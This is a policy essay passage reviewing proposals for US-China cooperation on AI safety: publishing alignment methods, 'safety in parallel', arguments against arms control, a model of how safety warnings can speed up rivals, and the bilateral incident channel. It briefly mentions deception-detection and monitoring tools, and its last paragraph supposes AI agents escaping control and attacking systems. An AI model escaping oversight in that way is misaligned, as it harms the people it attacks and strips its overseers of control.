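*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the boldest case for sharing. It proposes that states publish the code, training procedures and tests behind their alignment methods but keep secret what makes their models powerful. A state that classified a better way of detecting deception would gain a temporary edge in safety, but everyone would still face the danger of a rival losing control of its AI. Publishing the method would reduce that danger while preserving the state's lead in capability.

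The essay describes sharing alignment methods as trading one second of lead time for ten minutes on the doomsday clock. It even holds, contrary to Rosenblatt and Berg, that these methods do not help a country win wars or build better products. If the essay is right, alignment methods confer no strategic advantage and a state loses nothing by sharing them.

RLHF is an obvious counterexample, which the essay acknowledges. It argues that interpretability tools, tests and monitoring systems add little capability, and that states could remove sensitive details before publishing methods that improve both safety and capability. Where this is impossible, it says, the state would have to accept a small loss. This is reasonable but contradicts the claim that sharing involves no loss. Removing details can also remove a method's benefit, as Anthropic found when it left a step out of its training on ethical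 dilemmas.

Even a tool used only for monitoring could have strategic value if it let an army delegate more to its AI. The essay also aims to prevent dictatorship, but published alignment methods could help a dictator replace human enforcers with AI that reliably obeys.

Publishing still has advantages that a private exchange with Beijing lacks. Researchers around the world can look for faults in a published method, and the country that published it gets the corrections. Openness also helps attract researchers, many of whom would rather work where they can publish.

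### Safety in parallel

Sheehan wants the two governments to cooperate without relying on trust or a treaty. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would make its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its security. They would meet to exchange warnings about new threats and good ways of testing for them. Binding agreements would be welcome but not required.

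The exchange would also show each side what the other is doing. Sheehan argues that without information, leaders will assume their rival has abandoned safety to win. A Chinese official could pretend to take a danger seriously, but an American expert who asked detailed questions would soon find out whether the Chinese side had thought about it. Good answers would be evidence that the Chinese side understood the danger, though they wouldn't show that its intentions were good. That evidence could still slow a race if each country is cutting corners on safety partly because it believes the other is.

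Sharing may also benefit the United States. Sheehan expects that Chinese researchers could make some breakthroughs in testing and safety, and thinks American officials could learn from China's system for registering and testing models. He would keep chip controls out of the talks. If China offered safety measures only in return for chips, he would have the United States walk away, because he does not think a government will do difficult safety work well as a grudging concession.

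Sheehan admits that his approach may not be enough. It would do little if both governments understood a danger perfectly and each still thought it had to race. But it requires little from either government, so both would lose little if it failed.

### The case against arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any agreement with China to limit AI. Their paper comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They expect American courts to hold American companies to an agreement while China breaks it, as Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union broke arms control treaties. China is also behind in the best models and chips, so a general slowdown would help it catch up.

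They think verification is close to impossible. An inspector can count missiles, but a model that does legal work can also write phishing emails or help design proteins, and switching between these uses changes nothing an inspector could count. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and skilled people. The paper discloses that Claude wrote most of the section containing the verification argument, from ideas that came up in a conversation with one of the authors.

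Most of this is an argument against promises of restraint. The United States could give China a method for keeping agents under control without needing China to keep a promise, and China would gain nothing by cheating. Dodge and Hochberg come closer to the question of sharing with their discussion of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to spread civilian nuclear technology. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. RLHF carries a similar risk, because a developer can use it to train whatever behaviour it wants. A standard for reporting accidents carries much less risk.

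They may also be too pessimistic about verification. They say that inspections and ceilings will not work for computing time, yet they want strict controls on chips, including those already in use abroad. Enforcing those controls would require knowing a good deal about where the chips are and who is using them. That knowledge would also help to check a limit on computing time, though it would not reveal what a model does.

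### How a warning can speed up a rival

A state can accidentally help its rival when it warns of a danger. Haotian Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models this with two competing laboratories. One finds proof that its model has a dangerous capability and can publish a warning, which helps defenders protect themselves. The warning does not include information about the laboratory's progress, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the rival learns that it may be falling behind.

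In his numerical example, speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the first laboratory is at an advanced stage, and nothing if it is not. Once the danger is confirmed, speeding up also reduces the rival's payoff by 6. The rival will therefore want to speed up if it thinks the laboratory is more than 60% likely to be advanced. Among all laboratories with such findings, 70% are advanced.

Advanced laboratories have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. This lowers their share of warnings to 60%, the point at which the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not. The rival speeds up after about 61% of warnings. The table shows the effects of a larger reward for warning, such as a subsidy or good publicity, and of letting laboratories also warn defenders in confidence. With no warnings, the accident risk in the example is 3.6%.

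| Arrangement | Public warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public warnings, moderate reward | 61% | −0.02 percentage points |
| Public warnings, large reward | 100% | +0.08 percentage points |
| Moderate reward, with a confidential channel as well | 8% | −0.16 percentage points |

The large reward produces more warnings but raises the risk, because the rival now speeds up every time. If a laboratory warns only to avoid an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, since the laboratory will warn only when the protection is worth more than the harm from a faster rival.

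There is some evidence that laboratories respond to news of each other's progress. Ding notes that OpenAI started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's public warning about Mythos in April 2026 changed OpenAI's plans.

The model is about companies, but the same thing could happen between closely matched states. News of the leader's progress would discourage a follower too far behind to catch up, but China is only months behind. Alignment methods can reveal progress just as warnings can, since a new technique for supervising agents that do AI research suggests that its inventor has such agents.

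Confidential reporting works in the model because the rival cannot see it. A direct line between Washington and Beijing would instead tell the rival first. That may be right when Chinese networks are in danger, but when a new capability is discovered, it might be better to warn the makers of vulnerable software.

### Why Beijing might distrust safety talks

Chinese officials have some reason to suspect that American safety talks serve an effort to contain China's rise. Washington asks China to be careful with advanced AI while trying to deny it the chips needed to build it. Former American officials also value the talks for the insight they give into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

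Chinese leaders also worry that the United States could use its AI to attack their networks, just as American officials worry about China, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026). Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that they say allow American surveillance. A government with these fears would be reluctant to run American safety software on its best models, much as Pakistan was wary of American locks for its nuclear weapons.

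This is circumstantial evidence of Beijing's view of the talks. In public, China has been keener than the United States on cooperation. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for the two countries to address AI risks together, while President Trump rejected global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Dodge and Hochberg would see this as a weaker country trying to slow a stronger one. So each side can read the other's interest in safety as a tactic.

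MacCarthy thinks trade could give both sides a better reason to cooperate. He proposes that a neutral body set standards for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of control, and that independent auditors certify any model that meets them, wherever it comes from. Chinese developers would then have a commercial reason to meet the standards, because certification would keep them in the American market. Certification would not settle the fear of surveillance or sabotage, which an ordinary safety test might miss.

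### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting dedicated to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip controls. During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents, with another round of talks in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the agreement in China.

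Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is close to what Sheehan recommended, and general testing procedures are among the least risky things to share. However, China's commerce ministry describes the first AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Sheehan wants safety kept out of the bargaining, which may be hard for officials who are also negotiating tariffs.

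After the summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would be hard to verify and easy to satisfy on paper, since even someone who approves a strike every minute or two would count as involved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" but gives no details. It adds that Washington tightened its chip controls just before the leaders met, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the strains on the relationship.

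Two days before the leaders met, nobody had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The contents of an alert will also matter. If American agents escaped, Washington could tell Beijing which systems they were attacking, and Chinese defenders could act without learning much about the model. An explanation of how the agents escaped would help China prevent the same failure but might also describe an ability that Chinese models do not yet have.
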